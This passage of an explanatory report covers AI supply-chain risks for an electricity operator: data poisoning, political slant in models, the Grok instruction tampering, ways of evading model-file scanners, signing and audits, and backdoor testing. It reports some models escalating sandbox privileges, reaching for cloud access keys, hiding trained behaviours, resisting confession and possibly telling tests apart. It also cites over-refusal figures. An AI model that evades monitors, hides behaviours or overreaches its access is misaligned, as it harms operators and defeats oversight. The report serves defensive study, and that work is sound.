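To test the effect of such text, the researchers further trained a Llama 2 model on 6,400 scripted articles. On questions about Chinese politics, its answers were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80 per cent of the time. Ordinary Chinese web text had a similar but weaker effect. Llama 2's original training data contained little Chinese, so a model originally trained on more Chinese text might change less.

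Waight and colleagues believe this influence has so far been unintentional, but somebody who knows about it could publish text for developers to collect. The best-known suspected attempt is the Pravda network of Russian websites. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported that ten chatbots repeated the network's false claims in about a third of its tests. A later academic study of four chatbots used different questions and found Kremlin disinformation in only about 5 per cent of answers. The researchers thought the chatbots cited such sites mainly when reliable ones had little on the subject. Chatbots that search the web can pick up a planted page immediately, without any training.

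### Preference training

After a model has learned from general text, its developer usually trains it on preferences. People or other models compare pairs of answers and choose the better one. A second model, called a reward model, learns from these choices to give each answer a score *r*. In the standard version, the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(*r*<sub>A</sub> − *r*<sub>B</sub>)</sup>).

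If the raters' guidelines take one point off an answer for criticising a certain company, raters will prefer an equally good answer without the criticism 73 per cent of the time (1 / (1 + e<sup>−1</sup>)). Over thousands of comparisons, the model learns to avoid criticising the company. A user who examined the model would find no written rule against doing so.

A host can also make a model more persuasive without retraining it, by using a reward model to choose among its replies. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), the system wrote at least 12 replies at each turn and sent the one that the reward model predicted would change the person's mind most. This raised the effect of a small Llama model from about 6 to 9 percentage points on a scale of agreement, which made it at least as persuasive as a version of OpenAI's much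 larger GPT-4o.

### How one instruction changed Grok for everyone

Hosts usually place their own instructions before each user's message, and changing these instructions can alter a model's answers within minutes. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, somebody changed the instructions for the Grok chatbot that replies to posts on the social network X. According to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025), Grok brought up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa for a few hours, even when a baseball podcast asked about a player's statistics.

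xAI, the company that makes Grok, said that an unauthorised change had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports that whoever made the change got around the company's review process. xAI reversed it, promised more checks and published Grok's instructions.

People noticed this change because it was so clumsy. The Decoder (2025) points out that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident that February. The February instruction told Grok to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Left-out sources are much harder to notice in an ordinary answer, and users discovered the instruction by getting Grok to reveal it.

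The electricity operator writes the instructions for its own downloaded model, so Alibaba could not do this to it, but someone who altered the chat template could.

### Measuring slant in Chinese models

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (2025) compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones and found that the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that one of the DeepSeek models, V3.1, repeated misleading party talking points in 5 per cent of its English answers and 12 per cent of its Chinese answers to one set of questions.

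This part of the test checked only for Chinese narratives, so repeating misleading claims by the American government would not have lowered a model's score. The announcement was also openly political. In it, US commerce secretary Howard Lutnick called relying on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted".

In NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, published that December, the Chinese model agreed with about 26 per cent of party talking points in Chinese, but only 7 per cent in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. NIST had enlarged its set of questions by then, so these scores are not comparable with the September ones.

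Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese models and five American ones, in up to 100 separate conversations each. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused to answer 60 per cent of the time, DeepSeek 36 per cent, Ernie Bot 32 per cent and ChatGLM 10 per cent. No American model refused more than 3 per cent of the time.

DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate about 22 per cent of the time, compared with about 8 per cent for BaiChuan and 6 to 10 per cent for the American models. DeepSeek may therefore mislead users more than BaiChuan, even though it refuses fewer questions. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology. Such errors may result from censorship, but models also make false claims about people who rarely appear in their training data.

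Chinese training text could explain part of the gap, but switching the questions to English made less difference than switching to an American model. The gap was also smaller on 30 less sensitive questions, which suggests that the Chinese models were not simply worse at answering. Pan and Xu say their study cannot prove that government rules caused the refusals.

Some models built on Chinese ones repeat official Chinese framing, but not all do. In *Guided Intelligence*, Colville, Yang and colleagues tested models from ten companies, some of which had built on Chinese models, and found the framing in every company's models. They also found it in DeepSeek versions with the refusals removed. The researchers judged answers by reading them and gave no error rates. The Swedish Psychological Defence Agency funded the study. Albergotti (2026), in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new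 research shows*, describes an exception. A DeepSeek model responded that there was no evidence of Uyghur detention camps, but researchers got the opposite response from a model trained on its answers.

### American and European models

American models also give more favourable answers about the Chinese government when users write in Chinese. Waight and colleagues asked the same questions in Chinese and English and had another model judge which answer was more favourable. The judge chose the Chinese answer 69 per cent of the time for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, 88 per cent for Claude Opus and 84 per cent for GPT-4o. These percentages measure how often the Chinese answer was more favourable, but not by how much. The researchers found a similar pattern in other countries with little press freedom.

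Some American models apply foreign speech restrictions to users who live elsewhere. *AI models can't hallucinate away Chinese censorship* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports a test that Meta's Oversight Board ran from Australia on ten models, most of them American. On average, the models refused 34 per cent of requests for political criticism concerning countries with restrictive speech laws and 14 per cent for freer countries. Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a protest flyer about Xi Jinping but wrote all five about Donald Trump. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused none of the political requests.

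Western models also have political leanings. *POW* (2025) cites a 2024 study in which 23 of 24 models scored left of centre on political tests. But slight changes in wording can change models' answers to such tests. Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, instead asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures in up to six languages, then had each model rate how favourable its own description was. American models answering in English described Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists more favourably, while Chinese models answering in Chinese did so for Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. The German model Teuken, which its makers designed to reflect European values, was a progressive outlier in French and Spanish.

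A model's country of origin doesn't predict every kind of bias. In *Hawkish AI?*, Reynolds, Jensen and Atalan asked models how to respond to more than 400 international crises. DeepSeek recommended more aggressive responses than GPT-4o, but so did Google's Gemini and a small Llama model. An analyst who switched from DeepSeek to Gemini to get less aggressive advice would have gained little.

### Do biased models change people's minds?

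A model that openly argues for a position can be very persuasive. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, 76,977 British adults each discussed a political issue with one of 19 models. A conversation with GPT-4o moved people's agreement by about 9 to 12 points on a 100-point scale, depending on the version. One month later, 36 to 42 per cent of the effect remained. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

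Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, found that a model's hidden bias affected people's decisions as well as their opinions. They asked 299 Americans to divide a city's budget between four services, then discuss it with a model that had secret liberal, conservative or neutral instructions. Republicans who got the liberal model moved 6.6 per cent of the budget away from public safety on average and added 5 per cent to education. Democrats who got the conservative model cut education by 5.7 per cent and added 5.5 per cent to veterans' services. People who noticed the bias were influenced about as much as those who didn't. The experiment did not test whether the changes lasted.

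A writing assistant can influence people through the text it suggests, even without arguing for a position. In *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, 2,582 people wrote about topics such as the death penalty while a model suggested how to finish their sentences. Their opinions moved towards the views in the suggestions, and most of them were unaware of the bias. Warnings did not prevent this shift, according to Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes*. But Orchinik and Rand (2026) found in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* that a short warning helped protect people who then talked with a persuasive model. Warnings may work better when users can see that they are being given arguments.

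Hidden political persuasion seems much weaker in everyday use. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) ran an experiment with 3,160 American voters who used a general-purpose chatbot. The chatbot had secret instructions to argue against some voters' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fit the conversation.

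| | Eight weeks of hidden arguments | One openly persuasive conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in opinion, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change on a five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| Change in support on a yes-or-no policy question | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

The chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4 per cent of conversations. The users it was meant to persuade rated it as slightly more biased than other users did and were slightly less willing to keep using it, and four in ten of them never saw the subject. The 1-point change on the policy question has a 95 per cent confidence interval from −1.6 to 3.7, so the true effect could be zero. If it were one point, it would change 100,000 answers among 10 million users, which could matter in a close election.

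These results may understate the danger to the electricity operator. A chatbot can bring up basic income naturally only in some conversations, but the operator's engineers ask their model to rate every ticket, so it could bias every rating without raising an unexpected subject. The budget experiment is a closer comparison because people asked the model for advice on a decision. Fisher and colleagues also cite studies in which biased text influenced hiring and medical decisions, although those studies used fixed text and often fictional tasks.

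### When does bias become an attack?

Buyl and colleagues argue that a neutral model may be impossible. Developers must choose which text to train on, which answers to reward and which requests to refuse, and these choices favour some values over others. On this view, Chinese and American models reflect different values, and calling only one country's models an attack is a political judgement.

Users can take a developer's values into account only if the developer discloses them. A government can also steer many companies in the same direction and punish those that disobey, so a customer who switches to another supplier in that country may get the same bias.

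The Chinese state's direction of AI services is well documented. China's 2023 rules ban content that harms the nation's image and require security assessments before many public services launch. CEIAS reports that 611 services had completed the required registration by November 2025. According to the regulator's own account of a 2025 campaign, quoted by Pan and Xu, BaiChuan stopped using questionable data and other companies got better at blocking politically sensitive content.

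The American government also tries to influence models. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that met his administration's definition of ideological neutrality. The order covers government purchases, so it is much narrower than the Chinese rules. But it gives developers a commercial reason to change models that other customers use.

Bias in a model can reasonably be called an attack when somebody deliberately arranged it, hid it from the people relying on the model and used it against their interests. The Grok change probably meets these conditions if xAI's account is true. The Chinese state articles in American models' training data do not, because nobody has shown that they were written to influence those models. Censorship in Chinese models is harder to classify, because an open refusal under a published law hides little, but a false biography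 of Liu Xiaobo would count as an attack if somebody had trained the model to give it.

As with other tampering, internal records would be the best evidence, such as guidelines for raters or a government order. Timing can also help. ChatGLM refused least often of the four Chinese models and was released before the 2023 rules took effect, but its origin in an academic project might also explain the difference. Comparing versions of one model from before and after an order would be more convincing, especially if the developer had changed little else.

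## What do file scans, signatures and supplier audits prove?

The electricity operator cannot see a developer's internal records, so it relies on checks it can run itself or evidence a supplier can show it. A model might come with a clean scan report, a valid signature, a list of components and a security certificate for the company that trained it. All four could be genuine and the model could still contain a backdoor, because each proves much less than that the model is safe.

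### What a scanner looks for

A static scanner reads a model file without loading it. For a pickle file, it compares every Python function named in the file's instructions with a list of forbidden ones. A clean result means no forbidden name appeared in the parts the scanner could read. An attacker can get a clean result by using a function that is missing from the list, or by packing the file in a way that the loader can handle but the scanner can't.

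JFrog's *PyTorch Users at Risk* (2025) describes three ways to evade Picklescan, the scanner that Hugging Face relies on. If an attacker gave an ordinary pickle file a PyTorch extension, Picklescan tried to read it as a PyTorch archive and failed, while PyTorch checked the contents and loaded it. Archives store numbers called checksums to reveal accidental damage, and a wrong checksum also stopped Picklescan but not PyTorch. Finally, Picklescan matched only exact package names, so it labeled a function from a subdivision of a forbidden package "suspicious" instead of "dangerous". JFrog, which sells a competing scanner, published the report in December, after Picklescan's maintainers had fixed all three flaws in September.

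Many functions are harmful only in combination, so adding more of them to a scanner's list of forbidden functions would not solve the problem. Nabeel and Starov, who built the TensorFlow model that steals a file during a prediction, used an AI agent to search TensorFlow's source code for functions with side effects an attacker could use. One function reads records from a file to build a dataset, and another sends debugging data to a different machine. Together they can steal a password file, but a scanner can't forbid them because ordinary models need such functions. Nabeel and Starov suggest having a language model read the whole sequence of operations and judge its purpose.

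### How often scanners are wrong

*I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) presents ModelShield, a tool that runs each model in an isolated process and records its requests to the operating system. Ali and Case used it on 145,000 models uploaded to three hubs in spring 2026 and found 41 malicious ones, all on Hugging Face. They also compared several tools on the 336 files that Kellas and colleagues collected to test PickleBall.

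| Tool | Method | Caught, of the 41 on Hugging Face | Caught, of 84 malicious test files | Wrongly flagged, of 252 harmless test files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Forbidden list | 12 | 75 | 16 |
| Picklescan | Forbidden list | 23 | 79 | 16 |
| ModelAudit | Forbidden list and other rules | 38 | 82 | 91 |
| PickleBall | Allowed list | Not tested | 84 | 51 |
| ModelShield | Runs the model | 41 | 47 | 0 |

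The first column of results favors ModelShield, because the 41 models are the ones it found. A fairer test used 10,000 of the models. Four static scanners flagged 565 of them, and the researchers confirmed by hand that 8 were malicious, of which ModelShield had caught only 5. The other 557 flagged models were false alarms. At that rate, the four scanners would raise about 180,000 false alarms across Hugging Face's 3.27 million repositories, far too many to check by hand.

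Ali and Case also tried four published attacks that misuse TensorFlow functions. ModelShield caught all four. Two of the static scanners could not read the file format, and the other two gave the same warnings for harmless models as for the attacks.

Running a model reveals only what it does during the test. Of the 37 test files that ModelShield missed, 23 ran but did only harmless things, such as printing a message. Others needed Windows or a missing package. A program that waited for a certain date would also pass.

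Simpler checks, such as comparing file sizes, can also help. One of the 41 models gave a stranger remote control of the victim's computer, and people downloaded it 108 times in three days without any warning from the hub's scanners. Its weights file was 10 kilobytes, but the model it was passed off as needs about 300 megabytes.

### Blocking known harm or allowing only known-safe content

An allowed list, such as the one in PyTorch's safe loader, blocks new attacks by default, but it also blocks some harmless models. JFrog argues that strict lists slow developers down and tempt them to turn the protection off, and that a well-maintained forbidden list is a better compromise. JFrog sells that kind of protection, but some evidence supports its warning. Kellas and colleagues found that the text-processing library Flair turns off PyTorch's safe loader to load its own models.

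The better choice depends on who is checking. A hub that rejected a fifth of harmless uploads would anger its users. The electricity operator needs only one model, so it can insist on safetensors weights, no custom code and a chat template that its engineers have read.

An allowlist also relies on the software behind each permitted name being genuine. *ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, 2026) showed that PyTorch's safe loader stopped only 39 of 1,000 malicious models if the victim had already installed an altered copy of a trusted library.

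None of these tools examines what the weights do. A backdoored model in a clean safetensors file passes them all.

### What a signature adds to a hash

Matching hashes show that two files are identical, as long as nobody can construct a different file with the same hash. Functions such as SHA-256 are designed to prevent this. Matching hashes do not show who made the files.

A signature adds the publisher's identity. The publisher keeps a private key secret and releases a matching public key. For a file *m* with hash *H*(*m*), the publisher computes

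*s* = Sign(private key, *H*(*m*)).

Anyone can then run Verify(public key, *H*(*m*), *s*), which succeeds only if the file is unchanged and the keys match. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a standard that applies this to a whole model. The publisher lists the hash of every file and signs the list, so a changed chat template fails the check just as changed weights do. (OpenSSF is the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group.)

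A valid signature proves that the holder of a particular key signed exactly these files. A user who checks that the signature comes from the right publisher would notice if an attacker had taken over an abandoned account name, or if an intruder at a hub had replaced a popular model. But a stranger can validly sign a malicious model under their own name, and if an employee poisons a model before release, the company will sign the poisoned version with its own key.

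*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from CoSAI, another industry group, recommends signing a model as soon as training ends, because an insider could alter it before publication. A signed record can also include claims about training data or test scores. The signature proves who made those claims, but the user must still decide whether to believe them.

The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 2026) discloses weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet but names no algorithms, so the public cannot tell whether the weaknesses affect model signatures.

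Adoption of model signing is uneven. According to Nvidia's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has signed all the models it publishes in its own catalogue since March 2025. IBM also signs models but calls the feature experimental. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype for Google's Kaggle hub that automatically signs each upload with the uploader's account identity. This is convenient, but anyone who stole the account could produce valid signatures. A public log of every signature would give the owner a chance to notice any they didn't make.

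*Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024), whose data include Hugging Face, found that publishers sign more when a registry requires it. Users must also verify the signatures, but Nguyen and colleagues found no such checks in the code they analysed.

Many people run a compressed copy of a model that the developer never signed. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined 198 of the most downloaded GGUF repositories to see whether an outsider could repeat the compression and get an identical file. None included enough information to do this. They usually lacked details of the software environment, which affects how a computer rounds numbers. When the researchers worked out the missing settings for four repositories, they reproduced seven of eight files exactly.

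A match of this kind proves that the volunteer compressed the model faithfully. It does not protect against a backdoor that compression switches on, because faithfully compressing the malicious original produces the malicious copy.

### Inventories and lineage tests

An AI bill of materials is an inventory of what went into a model or product, such as the base model, datasets and software packages with their versions. It is most useful after someone discovers a problem. When the poisoned versions of LiteLLM were discovered, a company with a good inventory could have searched it for those versions in minutes. But the supplier writes the inventory and may leave out a component, by mistake or on purpose, or list a dataset only by name.

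Lineage tests try to check which base model a product uses without relying on the supplier's word. *Stemma* (2026) sorts a model's answers into a fixed set of choices and compares the pattern with a known model's. Fine-tuned copies often keep their parent's pattern, which independently trained models are less likely to share. The method only requires sending questions to the model, so the operator could use it on a hosted product.

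A similar pattern does not show which of two models came first. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) infers parentage from the way fine-tuning makes a model assign higher probability to its training examples, a change that its descendants inherit. On 25 family trees that the researchers built themselves, the method picked the right parent 74 per cent of the time. If errors were independent, it would get both links from a grandparent to a grandchild right only about 55 per cent of the time (0.74<sup>2</sup>). Reaching 74 per cent also required the fine-tuning examples, which an outsider seldom has.

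Some tests of these methods depend on the labels that the methods are meant to replace. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) takes the base model named on Hugging Face as the correct answer, so a false label would count as true. Even a correct match only identifies the parent model, which helps the operator if somebody has already found a fault in that parent.

### What a security certificate covers

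Large suppliers often show customers a SOC 2 report or an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate. In a SOC 2 report, an independent accountant describes a company's security controls and gives an opinion on them. For the more demanding type of report, the accountant tests samples of evidence covering several months, for example to see whether departing employees lost their access on time. An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate shows that a company has a system for managing information security risks. Companies can also be certified under a newer standard, ISO/IEC 42001, for how they manage AI.

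A supplier helps set the scope of its audit, so a certificate might cover its chat service but not the computers it uses to train models. A site inspection adds evidence about locks, cameras, visitor records and whether staff follow the written procedures, but it doesn't show what a model's weights do.

These audits are still useful. An auditor can confirm that a developer requires two people to approve any change to the weights, which makes tampering harder for a single bribed employee. For a hosted model, the auditor may also check who can read customers' requests. But a company can follow every control and still obey a government order to hand over data.

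Auditors would struggle to inspect training data even if it were in scope. Souly and colleagues trained their largest model on 260 billion tokens, or 260 million documents if the average document has 1,000 tokens, and 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor. An auditor who read 10,000 of the documents at random would have about a 1 per cent chance of seeing a poisoned one (10,000 × 250 / 260 million), and might not recognise it. For an even chance of seeing one, the auditor would have to read about 720,000.

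Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026) calls for developers to let independent auditors examine their data, filters and training. Semgrep, which sells code-scanning tools, cites a 1984 lecture by the computer scientist Ken Thompson. He described a compiler (a program that turns source code into runnable software) that secretly added a backdoor to what it built, including later versions of itself. Reading the source code of those later versions would not have revealed the backdoor. Similarly, an auditor might need to examine the older models that wrote or filtered the model's training data.

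### Could a developer prove how it trained a model?

The most direct check would be to repeat the training and compare the weights. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for each token, so training the operator's 30-billion-weight model on 15 trillion tokens would take about 2.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. A chip that performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second would need about 1.9 million hours, which would cost nearly $5 million at $2.50 an hour. The auditor would also need the data, the code and a way to make different chips round numbers identically.

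An auditor could repeat only part of the run. Suppose the developer saves the weights at regular points that divide training into *n* segments, and someone tampered with *m* of them. If the auditor repeats *k* segments chosen at random, the chance of catching the tampering is about

1 − (1 − *m*/*n*)<sup>*k*</sup>.

Repeating 50 of 1,000 segments would cost about $235,000. It would almost certainly detect tampering in 100 segments, but would have only a 5 per cent chance of detecting a change to a single segment.

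Cryptography makes it possible to check how a model was trained without repeating the training or seeing the data. The developer first publishes short fingerprints that commit it to particular data and weights. It then produces a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces others that it followed the declared steps without revealing the data. The proof is quick to check but slow to produce. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) report in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* that proving one step of adapter training takes two to four minutes for models of 3 to 13 billion weights, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself.

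This may be practical for fine-tuning. At four minutes a step, a cloud company could prove a run of 1,000 steps in about three days. The proof would assure the operator that nobody had added anything to its tickets. If full training had the same overhead, proving the $5 million run would cost nearly $5 billion.

*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) also treats a proof of full training as too computationally demanding and proposes proving test results instead. The developer commits to the weights before the auditor chooses test texts, then proves how well those weights score on them. Proving the main calculations takes about two minutes for a model with 13 billion weights. This prevents a developer from passing the test with one model and selling another, but a backdoored model would pass unless the auditor's texts happened to contain the trigger.

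Xia and colleagues also discuss secure hardware, which can attest to what program it ran. Attestation is much faster than a cryptographic proof but requires trusting the chip's manufacturer.

Full proof of training would rule out a secret edit to the weights after the declared run, but not poisoned data. A proof that the developer trained on its declared documents is just as valid if 250 of them are poisoned.

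### How the checks apply to the three harms

| Check | What passing establishes | Malicious code | Spying | Algorithmic influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scan with a forbidden list | No listed function appeared in the parts the scanner read | Catches some known attacks in files | Catches some hidden programs that send data out | No protection |
| Allowed list or safetensors only | The weights file can call only permitted functions, or none | Blocks most code that runs on loading, but not bad scripts the model writes | Blocks most hidden programs in the weights file, but not leaks through an agent's tools | No protection |
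| Hash or signature | The files match a known copy, or a known key holder signed them | Exposes changes made after signing | Exposes changes made after signing | Exposes changes made after signing |
| Inventory | The supplier declared these components | Speeds up the response to a known bad package | Can list outside services that receive data | Can name the declared base model and datasets |
| Lineage test | The model probably came from a certain parent | Links it to a parent with known faults | Links it to a parent with known faults | Links it to a parent with known bias |
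| Supplier certificate or inspection | Certain controls worked when the auditor checked | Makes tampering by staff and intruders harder | Gives some assurance about who can read customers' data | Little protection |
| Repeated or proved training | The declared data and steps produced these weights | Rules out later edits to the weights, but not poisoned data | Rules out later edits to the weights, but not a host that reads requests | Rules out undeclared training, but not bias in the declared data |

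## How much can testing a model's behaviour reveal?

A model can pass every file check and still misbehave, so the electricity operator's engineers also need to test how it responds. In black-box testing, they send the model inputs and study its outputs without examining its weights or internal activity. Most customers of a hosted model can test it only this way. Black-box testing measures common faults well but is much weaker at finding rare or deliberately hidden ones.

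### How many clean tests are enough?

Suppose a model does something harmful with probability *p* on each call, independently of its other calls. The chance that *n* calls all look clean is

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> ≈ e<sup>−*pn*</sup>.

If a model performs a harmful act in a fraction *p* of calls, a tester needs about 3/*p* calls for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. Cohere saw the Qwen model attempt the upload in fewer than one call in 100,000. At a rate of exactly one in 100,000, a tester would need about 300,000 calls, and a tester who made only 1,000 would miss the behaviour 99 per cent of the time.

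By the same formula, if *n* calls produce no harmful act, the tester can be 95 per cent confident that the rate of harmful acts is below about 3/*n*. After 300,000 such calls, the rate could still be as high as one in 100,000.

Some requests are riskier than others. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, give each request its own probability *p*<sub>*i*</sub> of producing the bad output. The chance of at least one bad output is then

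1 − (1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>)(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)…(1 − *p*<sub>*n*</sub>),

and a few requests often account for most of it. The researchers measured these probabilities on a small set of requests, then used the ten highest to forecast the worst case in a much larger set. When they forecast from 900 requests to 90,000, they came within a factor of ten of the true risk in 86 per cent of their forecasts about misuse, such as requests for help with making dangerous chemicals.

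An engineer who runs the model can sometimes calculate the probability of a particular bad output instead of making thousands of calls. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so the engineer can multiply the probabilities of the tokens in that output. For example, a single calculation can show that the model would write a certain upload command once in a million attempts. But the engineer must already know which command to look for and which request might produce it.

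### Why ordinary tests miss a chosen trigger

All these calculations assume that the test requests resemble the ones the model will receive in use. An attacker who plants a backdoor can break that assumption by choosing a trigger that testers won't think of. If a share *π* of the test inputs contain the trigger and the backdoor then works with probability *a*, each test exposes it with probability *πa*. If *π* is zero, a backdoor that works 96 per cent of the time will pass any number of tests. The 3/*n* rule still gives a correct upper limit on the rate of harm, but only for inputs like those in the test.

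Testing every possible trigger is impractical. Some models have a vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens, which gives 150,000<sup>3</sup>, or about 3.4 quadrillion, three-token sequences. At 1,000 tests a second, trying them all would take about 107,000 years. The trigger might also be longer, or depend on a date or on several earlier messages.

Testers looking for a trigger can improve on random guesses. In experiments by Boisvert and colleagues, a trigger that read like normal website text worked far more reliably than a random string. The operator's engineers could therefore start with phrases an attacker would plausibly choose, such as the names of the company and its substations, or future dates.

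Another way to search for a backdoor's trigger is to feed each of a model's answers back to it as the next prompt. Hasan and Hossain (2026) tested this in *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*. They expected the text to drift towards the fine-tuning data, which would include the trigger. They planted backdoors in six models with 3 to 15 billion weights and started with 20 ordinary prompts, such as a request for a coffee recipe. Repeating the same prompt exposed a backdoor in only one of the 120 combinations of prompt and model. Feeding answers back exposed one in 23 of the 120, and detected the backdoors in five of the six models.

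The sixth model passed the test from all 20 starting points, so passing is weak evidence that a model has no backdoor. The planted backdoors printed explicitly malicious text that a program could recognise. A backdoor that made a model leave one safety check out of a substation script would be much harder to spot.

Testers can miss hidden behaviours even when no secret phrase is needed to trigger them. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of a Llama model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret loyalty to a country. They also trained the models not to admit to these behaviours. An investigating agent then questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. When the agent could use only ordinary conversation, at least one guess was right in 35.5 per cent of runs.

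The best tool raised this to 58 per cent. It had a second model write many varied openings for the suspect model to continue as plain text, outside the usual chat format. Most of the gain came from models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions of it. The gain largely disappeared for models that had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training against confessing. A real attacker could choose the training method that is harder to audit.

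### Changing one detail at a time

Testers do better when they have a specific suspicion. They can then use matched prompts, as Hirundo did when it changed only the customer's name, and run each version many times.

Testers can easily change more than one detail by mistake. Booz Allen, whose study reported that some Chinese models wrote worse code for a US agency, also gave models longer descriptions of the user. One description said that an American engineer worked under strict security reviews and specific US standards, while the description of a neutral engineer included no such details. If the models wrote safer code for the American, the mention of security could be the reason. The firm therefore added a description that named a US federal agency without mentioning security standards.

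It used that description in a task where models had to find ten flaws the researchers planted in an app. Planted flaws let testers count how many a model misses without using another model to judge its answer.

Booz Allen says that most companies run each version of a prompt only once before they accept a model. Suppose the operator's model writes an unsafe script 10 per cent of the time under an invented company name and 20 per cent of the time under the real one. With one script for each name, the possible results are:

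| Result of one run per name | Chance |
|---|---|
| Both scripts safe, or both unsafe | 74% |
| Only the script for the real name unsafe | 18% |
| Only the script for the invented name unsafe | 8% |

The real name doubles the risk, but the test shows no difference about three times out of four and sometimes shows a lower risk for the real name. The engineers would need about 200 scripts per name for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level.

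The engineers can also compare the model with one they trust more, preferably built on a different base. If the two models disagree about the urgency of 5 per cent of 50,000 old tickets, there will be 2,500 disagreements, most of them probably harmless. Sorting these by substation, manufacturer and date is more informative than reading them one by one. If the models disagree on 60 of one substation's 100 tickets, instead of the expected five, the engineers know to investigate that substation's tickets. But the comparison will miss a trigger that never appears in the old tickets, and it may miss a bias that both models learned from public text.

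### Agent tasks with decoy secrets

Conversation alone is a poor test of an agent. JFrog built an altered Qwen3-8B that behaved normally unless it had access to a shell, so a tester who only asked it questions would have found nothing wrong.

A better test runs the agent in a realistic copy of the environment where it will work. The operator's engineers could fill the copy with invented tickets and a decoy access key, a random string that exists nowhere else. If the key appears in an outgoing message, this is almost certainly not a coincidence. The agent might disguise the key before sending it, so besides searching for the key, the engineers should record all network traffic and every command.

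The test network should also give believable replies, because a sandbox that refuses every connection shows an agent's first attempt but not what it would have done next. For example, when Cohere's Qwen model tried to contact the address that supplies cloud access keys, the sandbox had no live keys to return. Returning a decoy key could have shown whether the model would try to send it elsewhere.

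Realistic tasks can also expose behaviour that nobody was looking for. In a separate offline test, Cohere's researchers saw the model try to create a disk in memory without administrator rights. When the container blocked this, the model used a Linux feature to give itself those rights inside an isolated area.

### Can a model tell that it is being tested?

A test is less useful if the model can recognise it and behave differently. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use. The team, which included researchers from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), collected 413 records of tests and 333 of real use, and asked each model whether each record came from a test. A model's score was the chance that it would rate a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect judgement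 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each developer of closed models did better than its predecessors.

Models show an ability to recognise tests when asked directly, but the evidence is mixed on whether they use it unprompted. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers deliberately trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, and a later finding that reasoning models' mentions of being tested have little effect on what they do. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to judge a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested too often for the results to be reliable.

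An attacker could add a condition to a backdoor's trigger so that it works only on requests that look real to the model. If nine out of ten test requests looked artificial, each request would be on average a tenth as likely to expose the backdoor, and a tester who had needed 300,000 calls would need three million.

The remedy is to build tests from real work. Li and colleagues describe an OpenAI method that takes a real conversation, removes the last answer and has the new model write a replacement. They found that the remaining text could still affect how real the conversation looked, because each developer's models have a recognisable style. The operator has an advantage because people wrote its ten years of maintenance tickets. Its engineers could replay those tickets in their original order, through the software the model will use at work.

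### How far does visible reasoning help?

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and that reasoning can reveal a reason that the answer leaves out. Booz Allen reports that when Kimi refused some politically sensitive requests, its answer looked like a polite ethical objection, but its reasoning cited Chinese law. A tester who read only the answers could have mistaken a political restriction for ordinary caution.

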